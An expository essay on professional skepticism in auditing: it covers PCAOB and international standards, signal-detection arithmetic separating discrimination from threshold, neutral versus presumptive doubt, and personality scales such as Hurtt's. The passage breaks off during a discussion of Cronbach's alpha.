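# Professional skepticism in auditors and inspectors, and whether it can be trained

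## What skepticism has to achieve in an audit

Auditing standards require professional skepticism, which means having a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. Regulators regularly complain that auditors show too little of it, and accounting researchers have tried to increase it with courses, instructions and rewards. Inspectors and investigators face much the same task, as do AI language models when people use them to check someone else's work. Making any of these reviewers object more often is fairly easy. Getting them to object to flawed work but not to sound work is harder, and counting objections alone doesn't show whether an experiment has achieved this.

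### The audit and its evidence

An audit of financial statements is an independent check on a company's accounts. Management prepares the statements. An outside accounting firm, paid by the company, then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard on the auditor's general responsibilities, *AS 1000*, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements are free of material misstatement. This is a high but not absolute level of assurance, so even a properly conducted audit can miss a material misstatement.

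A misstatement is an error or fraud in the figures or disclosures under audit. A clerk who accidentally enters an invoice twice creates a misstatement, and so does a manager who deliberately records a sale that never took place. Estimates are less clear-cut because, for example, nobody knows exactly how much of what customers owe will go unpaid. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, which covers the evaluation of audit results, an estimate outside the range of reasonable values is a misstatement, and the auditor measures it as the difference between the estimate and the nearest reasonable value. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the total mix of information. Even a small misstatement can be material if someone made it on purpose.

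Auditors cannot watch a year's transactions happen, so they read the company's ledgers, contracts and invoices and question its staff. Much of their evidence therefore comes from the company being audited. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence that auditors obtain themselves as more reliable than evidence they get indirectly. When auditors use a report that the company produced, they have to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. Asking staff is never enough on its own to establish whether a control works.

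A bank record or a customer's order originates outside the company, but the company could have altered the file before giving it to the auditor. A newer rule addresses this risk for electronic information in audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must find out how the company received and handled the information, and must test either the information itself for changes or the controls over it. Auditors aren't expected to be experts in forged documents, but they have to respond when something suggests that a document may not be authentic, and noticing it depends on skepticism.

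Auditors also rarely look at everything. In an example from the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatements in those 50 items. The auditor projects a $60,000 overstatement for the whole population and compares it with the tolerable misstatement for the account. A sample can lead an auditor to pass a balance that contains a material misstatement (incorrect acceptance) or to conclude that a sound balance is materially wrong (incorrect rejection). The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection as a problem of efficiency, since further work would ordinarily correct it, and incorrect acceptance as a problem of the audit's effectiveness.

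Auditors can miss a misstatement even if they expand the sample to include every item. They may fail to recognize it in a document in front of them, or choose a test that could not have found it. For instance, confirming the customer debts on the books will not reveal debts that the company left off.

### Two ways to catch more misstatements

Psychologists who study detection describe these errors in terms that apply to any kind of reviewer. The hit rate is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged. Both rates depend on two separate properties of the reviewer. Discrimination is how well the reviewer tells flawed items from sound ones, regardless of how readily the reviewer flags items. The threshold is how much evidence of a flaw the reviewer needs before flagging an item.

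Suppose a reviewer looks at 1,000 account balances, 50 of which contain a material misstatement. She flags 40 of the 50 misstated balances (80%) and 190 of the 950 sound ones (20%). Her firm then tells her to be more skeptical, and she starts to catch 90% of the misstatements. This could have happened in two different ways.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
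|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 20% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| After, with a lower threshold | 90% | 34% | 45 | 323 | 12% |
| After, with better discrimination | 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |

Either way she finds five more misstatements, so a firm that looks only at the misstatements she catches will see the same improvement. The total number of flags is misleading, because it rises from 230 to 368 when she merely lowers her threshold and falls to 140 when she gets better at the job. A researcher who measured skepticism by the number of flags would conclude that the better reviewer had become less skeptical.

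The arithmetic comes from signal detection theory. Imagine that each balance leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, that suspicion of sound balances follows a bell curve, and that suspicion of misstated balances follows a second curve of the same shape, further to the right. Discrimination is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The usual symbol is d′:

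d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve. Before the instruction, the reviewer's d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. With the lower threshold it is 1.28 − (−0.41), or 1.69, which is the same apart from rounding. She has moved the cut-off to the left, so more of both curves lies to the right of it. With better discrimination d′ is 2.56, because the curves are farther apart.

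A lower threshold can still be worthwhile. The reviewer who lowers hers finds five more misstatements but raises 133 more false flags, or about 27 needless inquiries for each extra misstatement. The exchange is a good one if a missed misstatement costs investors more than 27 inquiries cost the firm, and the PCAOB's relaxed view of incorrect rejection tends to support it. But someone has to do the further work to resolve false alarms, and audit budgets are tight. Better discrimination avoids this tradeoff, because the reviewer finds the same five extra misstatements while raising 95 fewer false flags than before.

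An auditor can get better at telling misstated balances from accurate ones by reading the same evidence more closely or by getting evidence that distinguishes them more clearly. Under AS 1105, more of the same type of evidence cannot make up for poor quality. An auditor who doubts a manager's explanation and asks the same manager three more questions has been skeptical in some sense, but has probably learned less than they would have by writing to the customer once.

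Calibration is a separate measure of how closely a reviewer's stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. In the "before" row, a reviewer who gave each flagged balance a 17% chance of misstatement would be well calibrated on those balances. A reviewer who gave every one of the 1,000 balances a 5% chance would also be well calibrated, but would not help the firm decide which balances to examine.

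### How rare material misstatements are

The figure of 50 in 1,000 is invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Real rates are hard to pin down, but the available evidence suggests that most balances are accurate or very nearly so. Durney, Elder and Glover (2014), in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, studied 160 samples that auditors at one large firm had used to test accounts, and found smaller and less frequent errors than earlier research had. According to Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer's preprint *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, the 160 samples came from 51 audits, nearly 60% contained no misstatement, and in 90% the misstatement was 0.5% of the recorded balance or less. An older National Academies report on statistics in auditing had already noted that audit data usually contain many zeros, which cause problems for ordinary statistical methods.

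Such figures probably run low. Auditors tend to sample where they have no grounds for suspicion, and they often examine suspicious or very large items one by one, outside the sample. More seriously, Caster, Massey and Wright point out that studies of error rates have mostly counted the errors that auditors detected, on the assumption that few others existed. An auditor who misses a misstatement records no error, so the data cannot show how often auditors miss misstatements, which is what one would want to know about a skeptical auditor.

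In a study by Brazel and colleagues of 112 audit seniors with an average of 34 months' experience, 26% said they had never detected a material misstatement. The researchers consider this consistent with a low base rate of misstatements, but it is only weak support, because the other three quarters had presumably found at least one. Still, an auditor tests many accounts in three years, so one or two finds would leave the rate per account low.

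When misstatements are rare, most of a reviewer's flags can be false. If only 10 balances in 1,000 were misstated, the original reviewer would raise 8 true flags and 198 false ones. With better discrimination she would raise 9 true flags and 99 false ones, so more than nine out of ten would still be false. Brazel and colleagues call this the false positive paradox, in which a red flag (a sign in the evidence that a misstatement may exist) more often than not has an innocent explanation. The auditor still has to follow it up. They call the usual result costly skepticism, meaning skepticism that was warranted and used up time or goodwill but found no misstatement. Good auditors should expect this result most of the time, even if their supervisors dislike it.

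So auditors learn from experience on the job mainly that their suspicions were wrong. Mark Peecher, an accounting researcher quoted by the University of Illinois, says new auditors tend to see fraud where none exists, while experienced ones have learned not to "cry wolf", to the point where they may see more innocence than there is. Their threshold for suspicion has risen, but their discrimination has not necessarily worsened and might even improve over the same years.

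Formal training has the opposite bias. According to Brazel and colleagues, firms routinely teach skepticism with cases that contain a misstatement. A trainee could therefore do very well by objecting to everything.

### From evidence to judgment to action

Much of the research on skepticism refers back to the model in accounting scholar Mark Nelson's 2009 paper, *A Model and Literature Review of Professional Skepticism in Auditing*. In the model, audit evidence combines with the auditor's knowledge, traits and incentives to produce a skeptical judgment, meaning that the auditor recognizes that the evidence may point to a problem. That judgment may or may not lead to skeptical action, such as gathering more evidence or telling a superior.

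The three inputs plausibly affect different parts of an auditor's judgment. Knowing how revenue fraud looks in the books, or which errors are common in which accounts, should help an auditor tell misstated balances from sound ones. A disposition to question people, or a bonus for raising concerns, seems more likely to change how much evidence the auditor needs before speaking up. This division won't hold everywhere, since a motivated auditor may also read more carefully and so judge balances more accurately. But it is a reason not to expect the same result from a course, a personality test used in hiring and a new bonus scheme.

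The usual measures do not separate these effects. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory*, observe that researchers commonly use higher risk assessments to measure skeptical judgment and greater demand for evidence to measure skeptical action. Both also rise when an auditor simply lowers the threshold for doubt. Nelson tied appropriate skepticism to the evidence the auditor has, so doubt should grow as red flags become more severe. An experiment can test this only if some participants see stronger signs of trouble than others, or if some of the accounts are sound.

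Brazel and colleagues built their experiment this way, and it also shows that auditors can recognize a warning sign without acting on it. Reported sales rose by 9% in every version of their case, while measures such as the number of customers and employees fell by a small, large or very large amount. Among auditors whose manager had just praised them for earlier costly skepticism, those who saw the steeper falls recognized that the figures fitted the reported sales less well, but they were no more likely to call for further work. An auditor who discriminates perfectly can still have a hit rate of zero if they never record their concerns in the file or raise them with the manager.

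Trait skepticism is a person's stable tendency to question, while state skepticism is what the person shows in a particular task and can change with circumstances. In the experiment reported in *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism*, auditors led to expect a low risk of fraud were less skeptical in their later work than auditors with no information about the risk, and those led to expect a moderate or high risk were more skeptical.

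A shift of this kind can be right, because a reviewer should need less evidence where misstatements are more common. If 200 of the 1,000 balances were misstated instead of 50, the reviewer with the lower threshold would raise 180 true flags and 272 false ones, and 40% of her objections would be correct instead of 12%. But the benefit depends on an accurate risk assessment. An auditor who wrongly expects little risk will require too much evidence before objecting, and will miss misstatements as a result.

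Traits and circumstances also interact. A research review published by IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, describes a study in which Robinson and colleagues (2015) varied inherent risk, roughly the chance that an account contains a misstatement, leaving aside the company's controls. As the risk rose, auditors low in trait skepticism increased their skeptical behavior more than auditors high in it. Perhaps the more skeptical auditors were already asking most of the questions they could. Or perhaps they pay less attention to risk and question everything to about the same degree, in which case hiring more of them would catch more misstatements largely by raising more alarms overall, including false ones.

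## How auditing standards define professional skepticism

American auditors have had written guidance on skepticism since the 1970s. Much of the argument about it concerns what auditors may assume about management's honesty. That assumption affects how readily they object, and therefore how often they raise false alarms or miss misstatements.

### From SAS 16 to SAS 99

Until 2003 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accounting profession's own association, wrote the auditing rules as numbered Statements on Auditing Standards (SAS). The PCAOB then adopted the existing statements as interim standards and has been replacing them since.

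Toba's *An Inquiry into the Concept of Professional Skepticism* (2019) dates the AICPA's emphasis on skepticism to the second half of the 1970s. SAS 16, the AICPA's *Independent auditor's responsibility for the detection of errors or irregularities* (1977), discussed what to do when an audit indicated that material errors or irregularities might exist. ("Irregularities" then meant deliberate misstatements and theft.) Under SAS 53, the AICPA's *Auditor's responsibility to detect and report errors and irregularities* (1988), due care meant appropriately considering that possibility from the start. The Auditing Standards Board, the AICPA committee responsible for the standard, said in its proposal that recent business failures had led the public to question whether auditors accepted enough responsibility for finding irregularities. It wanted to expand that responsibility and describe the kinds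 of client that pose more risk, which would give an auditor grounds for concern before anything in the books looked wrong.

SAS 82 replaced SAS 53 for periods ending on or after December 15, 1997, and gave auditors more practical guidance on fraud, according to the Journal of Accountancy. It also added paragraphs on skepticism to the general section on due care. The version the PCAOB inherited contains the classic statement of the neutral view: "The auditor neither assumes that management is dishonest nor assumes unquestioned honesty." The next sentence says that belief in management's honesty does not justify accepting weak evidence. The SAS 82 text on fraud, which survives as the PCAOB's *AU Section 316A*, states that managers might create fictitious invoices, but also that an audit rarely involves authenticating documents.

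The AICPA issued SAS 99 in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. The standard required auditors to keep a mindset that recognizes fraud could be present, "regardless of any past experience with the entity" and regardless of their beliefs about management's integrity. The PCAOB later carried over this wording. When the draft standard appeared, the Journal of Accountancy noted that it left auditors' formal responsibilities for fraud unchanged and introduced new concepts and guidance to help auditors meet them.

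How far SAS 99 departed from the neutral view is open to dispute. Toba writes that it deleted the profession's neutral statements. But the neutral sentence stayed in the due-care section, to which SAS 99 refers the reader, and the PCAOB was still quoting it in its *Professional Skepticism Briefing Paper* (2017). Gissel (2018), in *Professional Skepticism*, follows Mark Nelson in reading SAS 99 as a case of presumptive doubt, in which the auditor assumes some dishonesty or error until evidence removes the doubt. That reading seems to go further than the wording, since a neutral auditor can also accept that fraud is possible. SAS 99 did clearly rule out using a good impression of management to dismiss that possibility.

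### Paragraph .11 of AS 1000

The PCAOB replaced the old due-care section, by then numbered AS 1015, with AS 1000, the standard on general responsibilities described earlier. The new standard applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. Paragraph .11 defines skepticism and lists five things included in exercising it. The board explained its choices in the accompanying release, *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024).

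The PCAOB's definition keeps the questioning mind and the critical assessment of audit evidence, and adds critical assessment of other information that the auditor obtains to comply with PCAOB rules. The board first proposed the wording "information related to the audit", which accounting firms called too broad. As an example of information that isn't audit evidence, the board gives Form AP, on which a firm reports who took part in an audit. An auditor filling in the form might notice that another firm's reported hours don't fit the work it was assigned.

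The first item on the list is to evaluate evidence objectively, including information that contradicts management's claims, and to consider whether the evidence is sufficient, relevant and reliable. One commenter wanted auditors to be required to search for contradictory evidence, but the PCAOB did not add that duty. An existing rule requires the auditor to do whatever work is needed to resolve a conflict between two sources, but it may not apply if the auditor never looks for a conflicting source.

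Auditors must also stay alert to conditions that may indicate a misstatement, whether from error or fraud. This includes noticing information that casts doubt on a document or answer they planned to use as evidence.

Under the PCAOB's final text, auditors must not be "satisfied with evidence that is less than persuasive". The draft would have told them not to rely on such evidence. A commenter objected that this would rule out using weak evidence even in combination with stronger evidence, and the board returned to the older verb, "satisfied". It left out the old sentence's phrase "because of a belief that management is honest", so the requirement now also covers an auditor who does not trust management but settles for less than persuasive evidence because a deadline is close.

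The fourth item is a slightly stricter form of the neutral view. AS 1015 barred an assumption of "unquestioned honesty", which arguably let auditors assume honesty provisionally. AS 1000 bars them from assuming either that management is honest or that it is dishonest. During the consultation, an investor group cited the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, which had recommended in 2000 that auditors do some forensic-style fieldwork. For that part of the audit, they would modify their neutral stance and presume that managers might be dishonest, might collude and might falsify documents. The PCAOB declined to adopt a presumption of dishonesty, saying it would have implications beyond the exercise of skepticism under the standard.

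Auditors must consider potential bias in management and in themselves. AS 1015 required them to be objective but had no separate item on their own bias. The board added one because auditors want to avoid conflict with management, finish before the company's filing deadline, keep costs low and please the client. They may also look for evidence that fits management's explanation or last year's conclusion (confirmation bias), or favor the output of an automated system even when other information contradicts it. Some commenters wanted to delete the reference to the auditor's bias because the rules on evidence already implied it. An investor group wanted to strengthen it by making auditors consider the bias that comes from being paid by the company. The board kept the short reference and suggested that auditors consider alternatives offered by other people and stay aware of contradictory information.

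This last item is the most relevant to whether skepticism improves judgment or merely produces more objections. A biased auditor underweights some evidence and overweights other evidence, so correcting the bias should help the auditor tell misstated balances from sound ones. But a warning about bias may not be enough to correct it, and an auditor who overcompensates will just object more.

### The international standard

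Auditors in many other countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISA), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA, collected the passages on skepticism in *Professional Skepticism in the 2014 IAASB Handbook*. The general standard, ISA 200, also defines skepticism as a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence, and it includes alertness to possible misstatement in the definition itself. It requires auditors to plan and perform the whole audit with skepticism. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Applying Professional Skepticism* (2018) quotes the same requirement from Canada's version of the standard.

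ISA 200 is more lenient than SAS 99 about an auditor's history with a client. According to the guidance that IRBA reproduces, auditors cannot be expected to disregard their past experience of management's honesty, but believing that management is honest does not excuse them from being skeptical or from obtaining persuasive evidence.

The rule that auditors may believe managers are honest but should not check less because of it makes most sense as a precaution against giving a clean record too much weight. A clean record is evidence of honesty and would ordinarily justify fewer checks. But the record comes from earlier audits, which would look equally clean if the auditor had missed something, and a manager planning a fraud has every reason to build trust first.

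Auditors may likewise accept records and documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise, in which case they must investigate further. The IAASB has since revised ISA 240, its separate standard on fraud. The revision applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so audits of calendar year 2026 still fall under the earlier version.

Glover and Prawitt (2013), in *Enhancing Auditor Professional Skepticism*, connect one rule in that earlier version with presumptive doubt. The rule requires auditors to presume a significant risk of fraud in how a company recognizes revenue, regardless of their past experience with the company or how honest its managers seem. An auditor may therefore have to be neutral about the managers but suspicious of the company's reported revenue, so the standards contain more than one starting point for skepticism.

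### The case for neutrality and the case for doubt

The neutral view fits the low rate of misstatements described in the previous section, since an auditor who doubted every balance would spend much of the audit dispelling false suspicions. Glover and Prawitt argue that applying presumptive doubt everywhere may impose unnecessary costs on the company and ultimately on its investors, whom the audit is meant to serve. Neutrality also requires auditors to give the evidence for and against a figure its proper weight, which they must do to tell misstated figures from correct ones. Auditors also need help from the company's staff. Toba observes that an engagement begins with tentative mutual trust, and a controller who feels accused may volunteer less information.

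Defenders of presumptive doubt can reply that auditors who try to be neutral don't stay neutral. According to Toba, management presents the accounts as correct and supplies plenty of evidence for them, and the auditor's job is then to substantiate them. An auditor who only follows this material will mostly find support for the company's figures. The pressures that the PCAOB listed when it wrote AS 1000 also push auditors toward accepting those figures, since agreeing with the client is cheaper and more pleasant. Starting from doubt might offset these pressures and leave the auditor close to neutral.

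Nelson based his 2009 model on the presumptive-doubt view. He defined skepticism by judgments and decisions that reflect a heightened assessment of the risk that a claim in the accounts is wrong, given the information available. The definition suits research because an experimenter can observe a risk assessment, but, as noted earlier, a lower threshold alone will raise that assessment. Researchers have since built questionnaires on both views, so the meaning of a score depends on which view the questionnaire uses.

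The argument for doubt depends more on unsettled facts than the other argument does. It assumes that auditors lean toward acceptance by a roughly known amount, so that the added doubt offsets the lean without overcorrecting. If some auditors lean heavily and others hardly at all, a uniform presumption of doubt will correct the first group but cause the second to raise needless alarms.

Glover and Prawitt propose avoiding the choice by placing skepticism on a continuum that runs from complete trust through neutrality and presumptive doubt to complete doubt. Complete trust falls outside professional skepticism. The neutral range is the widest because they expect most claims in the accounts to belong there. Even within that range, auditors gather more evidence as the risk rises. Presumptive doubt suits accounts with significant risk, complex judgments or signs of fraud. Complete doubt is for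 cases where tests have already revealed errors or fraud likely to lead to a material misstatement, and the auditor then uses the methods of a forensic investigator.

The auditor finds the right place on the continuum by assessing risk at the start, and moves along it as evidence comes in. This is the most sensible of the three positions, because the threshold for objecting changes with the risk. Its weakness is that an auditor who trusts management too much will tend to assess the risk as too low. Glover and Prawitt say auditors should keep challenging the initial assessment, but an auditor who assesses the risk as low will gather less evidence to challenge it with. A committee of the six largest accounting networks, which bear the cost of extra audit work, commissioned and funded the paper.

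### An unexplained fall in a bad-debt allowance

An invented case shows how the three approaches differ. A company's customers owe it $10 million at the end of both this year and last. Last year management set aside an allowance of $500,000 for debts it didn't expect to collect. This year it set aside $300,000, which makes profit $200,000 higher than if it had set aside the same amount as last year, and nothing in the file explains the change. When asked, the credit manager says customers are paying faster.

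A neutral auditor treats the manager's explanation as a claim that may or may not be true. She checks how much cash has come in since the year end and whether the debts are more recent than last year's. If the results fit it, she accepts the allowance.

An auditor with presumptive doubt starts by assuming that $300,000 is too low and asks what evidence would show otherwise. He makes the same checks but doesn't take the company's list of debts by age as given. He traces a sample of debts back to the original invoices, in case someone has re-dated old debts to make them look recent. He also finds out whether the company gave customers more time to pay, and looks for outside information about the largest debtors.

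Under the continuum view, the choice between these programs depends on the risk. If $200,000 is small for this company and its past allowances have proved accurate, the neutral auditor's checks may be enough. If the extra profit lifted the company just over a bonus target, the auditor should start from doubt. If a re-dated invoice turns up, the auditor should stop treating the allowance as a possibly mistaken estimate and investigate who changed the date.

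Some arithmetic shows what the different starting points do. Suppose that 90% of sound allowances would pass a given check, and so would 30% of allowances that are materially too low. If the auditor's initial estimate of the chance that the allowance is too low is p, then after it passes the check the estimate becomes:

0.3p / (0.3p + 0.9(1 − p))

The neutral auditor thinks, from experience of similar companies, that the chance is 10%. Declining to assume either honesty or dishonesty does not commit her to even odds. The doubting auditor acts as if the chance were 50%. Both stop checking once their figure falls below 5%. After one passed check, the neutral auditor's figure drops to 3.6%, so she stops. The doubting auditor's figure drops to 25% after the first check, 10% after a second independent check, and 3.6% after a third.

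Now suppose each auditor objects as soon as a check fails. The neutral auditor, with one check, has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The doubting auditor, with up to three checks, has a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 27%. He objects to sound allowances more often, but he is better at distinguishing them from unsound ones, with a d′ of 2.54 compared with 1.81.

Doubt helped here only because it led the auditor to collect additional evidence that did not depend on the credit manager. The auditor also has to do up to three times the work, which is hard to justify for every estimate in the accounts. Presumptive doubt is therefore easiest to defend where further independent evidence exists and the figure matters.

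The arithmetic covers only how hard an auditor tests one account. Toba calls this the depth of skepticism and distinguishes it from the width, meaning how broadly the auditor doubts the financial statements. If customers are not paying faster, some of them may never have bought anything. An auditor who tests the allowance thoroughly could miss this by never asking whether the sales were real. Toba argues that academics have concentrated on depth. Toba also regards neutrality and presumptive doubt as complementary, since auditors shift between levels of skepticism as the risks change.

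### What a regulator can see

Regulators cannot directly observe an auditor's attitude. After the audit, inspectors read the file, which records procedures, evidence and conclusions. The PCAOB added no documentation requirement specific to skepticism in AS 1000. According to the board, auditors can demonstrate skepticism by documenting their work and conclusions as they ordinarily would.

*Maintaining and Applying Professional Skepticism in Audits* (2012), a PCAOB staff alert, reported that inspectors continued to find audits in which the circumstances suggested too little skepticism. It noted that regulators in seven other countries, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, had raised similar concerns. Its examples all describe gaps in the audit work. In one audit, the company had stopped making a significant product line and had sold none of it for nine months, yet the auditors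 tested the main assumptions behind the inventory reserve only by asking about them. In another, the auditors had several outside prices for some hard-to-value financial instruments and tested the company's valuation against whichever price was closest to it.

Picking the closest price is better evidence of the auditors' attitude than failing to test an inventory reserve. Auditors might fail to test a reserve because they were short of time, badly supervised or unaware of what the standard required. The PCAOB staff acknowledged that poor work can have causes other than a lack of skepticism. Those causes are less likely to explain the choice of price, since the auditors had the other prices in hand and chose the one that favored the client.

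The alert's strongest example comes from a February 2012 disciplinary order against Ernst & Young and four accountants. Partners had let a company use an exception to the rules on reserving for product returns, although the plain language of the exception and the firm's own guidance were against it. When the firm's internal reviewers questioned this, some of the partners decided that the exception did not support the accounting. With colleagues, they then produced a different and equally deficient justification for the same result. The regulator could see something close to an attitude in the file, because the partners kept their conclusion after abandoning their first reason for it. Few audits leave such a record, and auditors who doubted a figure and resolved the doubt may leave much the same paperwork as auditors who simply completed a checklist.

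Inspection findings also provide little evidence about excessive doubt. An auditor who investigates a false alarm produces a longer file and a higher bill, but an inspector is unlikely to report either as a deficiency. Regulators typically mention skepticism as something that was missing when an audit failed, and Nelson inferred from this that they lean toward presumptive doubt. But a regulator committed to the neutral view would do the same, since people who examine failed audits mostly see misstatements that someone missed. Firms probably learn from such findings that the danger lies in doing too little, since doing too much only adds expense.

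Auditors and inspectors may mean different things by "professional skepticism." Glover and Prawitt point out that neither "a questioning mind" nor "a critical assessment" specifies how much questioning is enough for a given risk. Nolder and Kadous call the concept ill-defined and would divide it into an attitude and a mindset. The mindset drives how the auditor processes information and covers the critical thinking the standards require. This division is useful because someone can have a suspicious attitude and still reason badly.

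Gissel asked practitioners whether skepticism has a standard definition or is open to individual interpretation. Of 66 auditors, 46 (70%) chose individual interpretation, and the result held across ranks and firm sizes. The sample was small and far from typical of auditors of large companies, since 30 worked at local firms and only four at the Big 4, the largest international firms. Only 22% of the people contacted for the wider survey replied.

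The question also forced a choice that some respondents didn't accept. One manager wrote that skepticism has a standard definition but that applying it is highly subjective. The survey shows only that most of these auditors expect their colleagues to differ. To test whether they actually differ, a researcher would have to give many auditors and inspectors the same file, perhaps one with an unexplained fall in an allowance, and compare how much more evidence each wanted.

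## Measuring skepticism as a personality trait

If some people are naturally more skeptical than others, a firm could get more skepticism by identifying and hiring them. In 2010, accounting scholar Kathy Hurtt published the questionnaire that researchers most often use to measure this trait. According to Baylor Business Review, a university magazine, she wanted to know what professional skepticism is and whether people can be made more skeptical. *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, by Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey, describes how some international firms have since used scores on the Hurtt scale in staff training.

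A skepticism score is useful to a firm only if high scorers audit differently. They might be better at spotting misstated accounts, or they might object to more accounts whether or not they are misstated. Researchers studying the scale have mostly tested whether high scorers show more doubt, which doesn't show which of these is true.

### The Hurtt scale

Hurtt based the scale's six dimensions on auditing standards and earlier audit research. *Expanding The Scope of Professional Skepticism in Qatar* (Awadallah and Saadullah, 2024) sorts them into three groups. The first covers how an auditor examines evidence and includes a questioning mind, suspension of judgment and a search for knowledge. Someone high in all three asks for reasons, waits for enough evidence before deciding and is curious. The second is interpersonal understanding, which is whether the auditor grasps what might lead the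 people who supply the evidence to give a slanted account. The third covers acting on the evidence and includes self-confidence and self-determination, which other researchers call self-esteem and autonomy. A self-determining auditor decides independently whether the evidence is sufficient, and a confident one is willing to challenge other people's opinions.

These qualities probably affect different kinds of errors. Curiosity may lead an auditor to better evidence, which should help distinguish misstated balances from sound ones. Confidence should make an auditor more likely to raise a doubt, whether or not the doubt is justified. Because the scale adds everything into one total, a curious but timid auditor can get the same score as a bold one with little curiosity.

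None of the six dimensions is distrust. Quadackers (2009), in *A Study of Auditors’ Skeptical Characteristics and Their Relationship to Skeptical Judgments*, links this to a philosophical distinction in Hurtt's earlier work. A methodological skeptic uses doubt to help find things out, while a dogmatic skeptic uses it to show that nobody can know anything. Hurtt had also reviewed how researchers in psychiatry, law, advertising and the mass media treated skepticism, and decided that their versions were of little use in auditing. Some advertising and news researchers define skepticism simply as distrust.

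Respondents rate how much they agree with each of 30 statements on a scale from 1 to 6. Agreement with eight of the statements indicates less skepticism, so the researcher subtracts those answers from 7 before adding up the total. If one of the eight were "I usually believe what I am told" (an invented example), an answer of 2 would add five points to the total. Totals can range from 30 to 180, with a midpoint of 105.

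Hurtt validated the scale on students, who averaged 132.7, and on professionals, who averaged 138.6. These figures come from *The link between trait and state professional skepticism* (Khan and Oczkowski, 2021), which found 35 studies that had used the scale. The mean across the studies that reported one was 135.2, or about 4.5 points per statement, so the typical respondent claims to be well on the skeptical side of the midpoint. People who choose accounting may really be that skeptical, but the wording also makes it easy to guess which answers look good, and few auditors would want to describe themselves as incurious or easily led.

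Comparisons between occupations provide some support for the scale. In a 2014 study by Pike and Smith, 319 certified fraud examiners averaged 144.9 and 294 certified public accountants averaged 137.3. A valid scale should show such a gap, although fraud examiners may also have learned to describe themselves as skeptics. Other comparisons are harder to explain. Robinson, Curtis and Robertson (2018) found averages of 131.2 for American audit seniors, 139.5 for undergraduates and 146.1 for graduate students, the reverse of the order Hurtt had found. Perhaps audit work reduces skepticism, or students rate themselves generously because they have not yet had to challenge a client.

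### Distrust as an alternative measure

The main alternative to the Hurtt scale is a scale that psychologist Julian Rotter published in 1967 to measure how much people trust others. Researchers reverse its scores, so that a person with little trust counts as highly skeptical. They use the reversed scale to represent presumptive doubt and usually take the Hurtt scale to represent the neutral view.

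| | Hurtt scale | Inverted Rotter scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of skepticism | Neutral view | Presumptive doubt |
| Number of items | 30 | 25 |
| Possible scores | 30 to 180 | 25 to 125 |
| Midpoint | 105 | 75 |
| Average score across studies | 135.2 | 74.8 |
| Studies found by Khan and Oczkowski | 35 | 4 |

Although the samples differ, respondents on average score well above the midpoint on questioning and curiosity and almost exactly at the midpoint on distrust. They evidently see no contradiction between having a questioning mind and having a neutral level of trust in people.

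*Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Quadackers, Groot and Wright, 2014) tested whether the inverted Rotter scale or the Hurtt scale better predicts what auditors decide. The 96 Dutch participants, mostly partners, managers and seniors, judged how likely management's explanation in a case was to be right, came up with alternatives, rated the likelihood of fraud and budgeted hours for further work. The study also varied the company's control environment, which includes how seriously the people in charge take internal controls. The inverted Rotter scale was more strongly associated with skeptical judgments and decisions than the Hurtt scale, particularly when the control environment was riskier. IFAC's *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III*, a review prepared as part of a project on skepticism by the IAASB, which sets auditing standards, includes this finding.

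The result is not very surprising, because someone who generally distrusts people will tend to distrust a manager's explanation. The questionnaire and the case therefore partly measure the same thing. The result also doesn't show that the distrustful auditors were right, since a low opinion of people makes auditors more likely to object to honest and dishonest managers alike.

The effect of the control environment is more encouraging. If distrust matters more when controls are weak, then distrustful auditors must have changed their judgments more between the strong and weak environments than trusting auditors did. That shows sensitivity to risk, which a reviewer who objects to everything lacks. In Robinson's 2015 study, described earlier, auditors low in trait skepticism responded more to rising risk, which is roughly the opposite. The studies used different measures and tasks, so they may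 not conflict, but together they do not establish that skeptical people in general adapt better to risk.

Quadackers's dissertation gives another reason for caution. Inverted trust was the best predictor of skeptical judgments there too, but auditors of higher rank were more trusting, and yet partners made the most skeptical judgments. Quadackers suggests that partners compensate for being more trusting. They may draw on their knowledge of how accounts go wrong, or they may simply feel responsible for the opinion they sign. Either way, selecting new auditors for distrust would not reproduce whatever makes partners skeptical.

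### Whether the scale measures six traits

Researchers often defend the Hurtt scale by citing its internal consistency, the tendency of people who score high on one item to score high on the others. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, runs from near 0 to 1, and the Hurtt scale averages about 0.85. Khan and Oczkowski treat this as evidence that the scale measures trait skepticism reliably and, in their conclusion, that it is valid, but validity does not follow from reliability.

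For items with equal variance, alpha depends on only two quantities, the number of items k and the average correlation r between pairs of items:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

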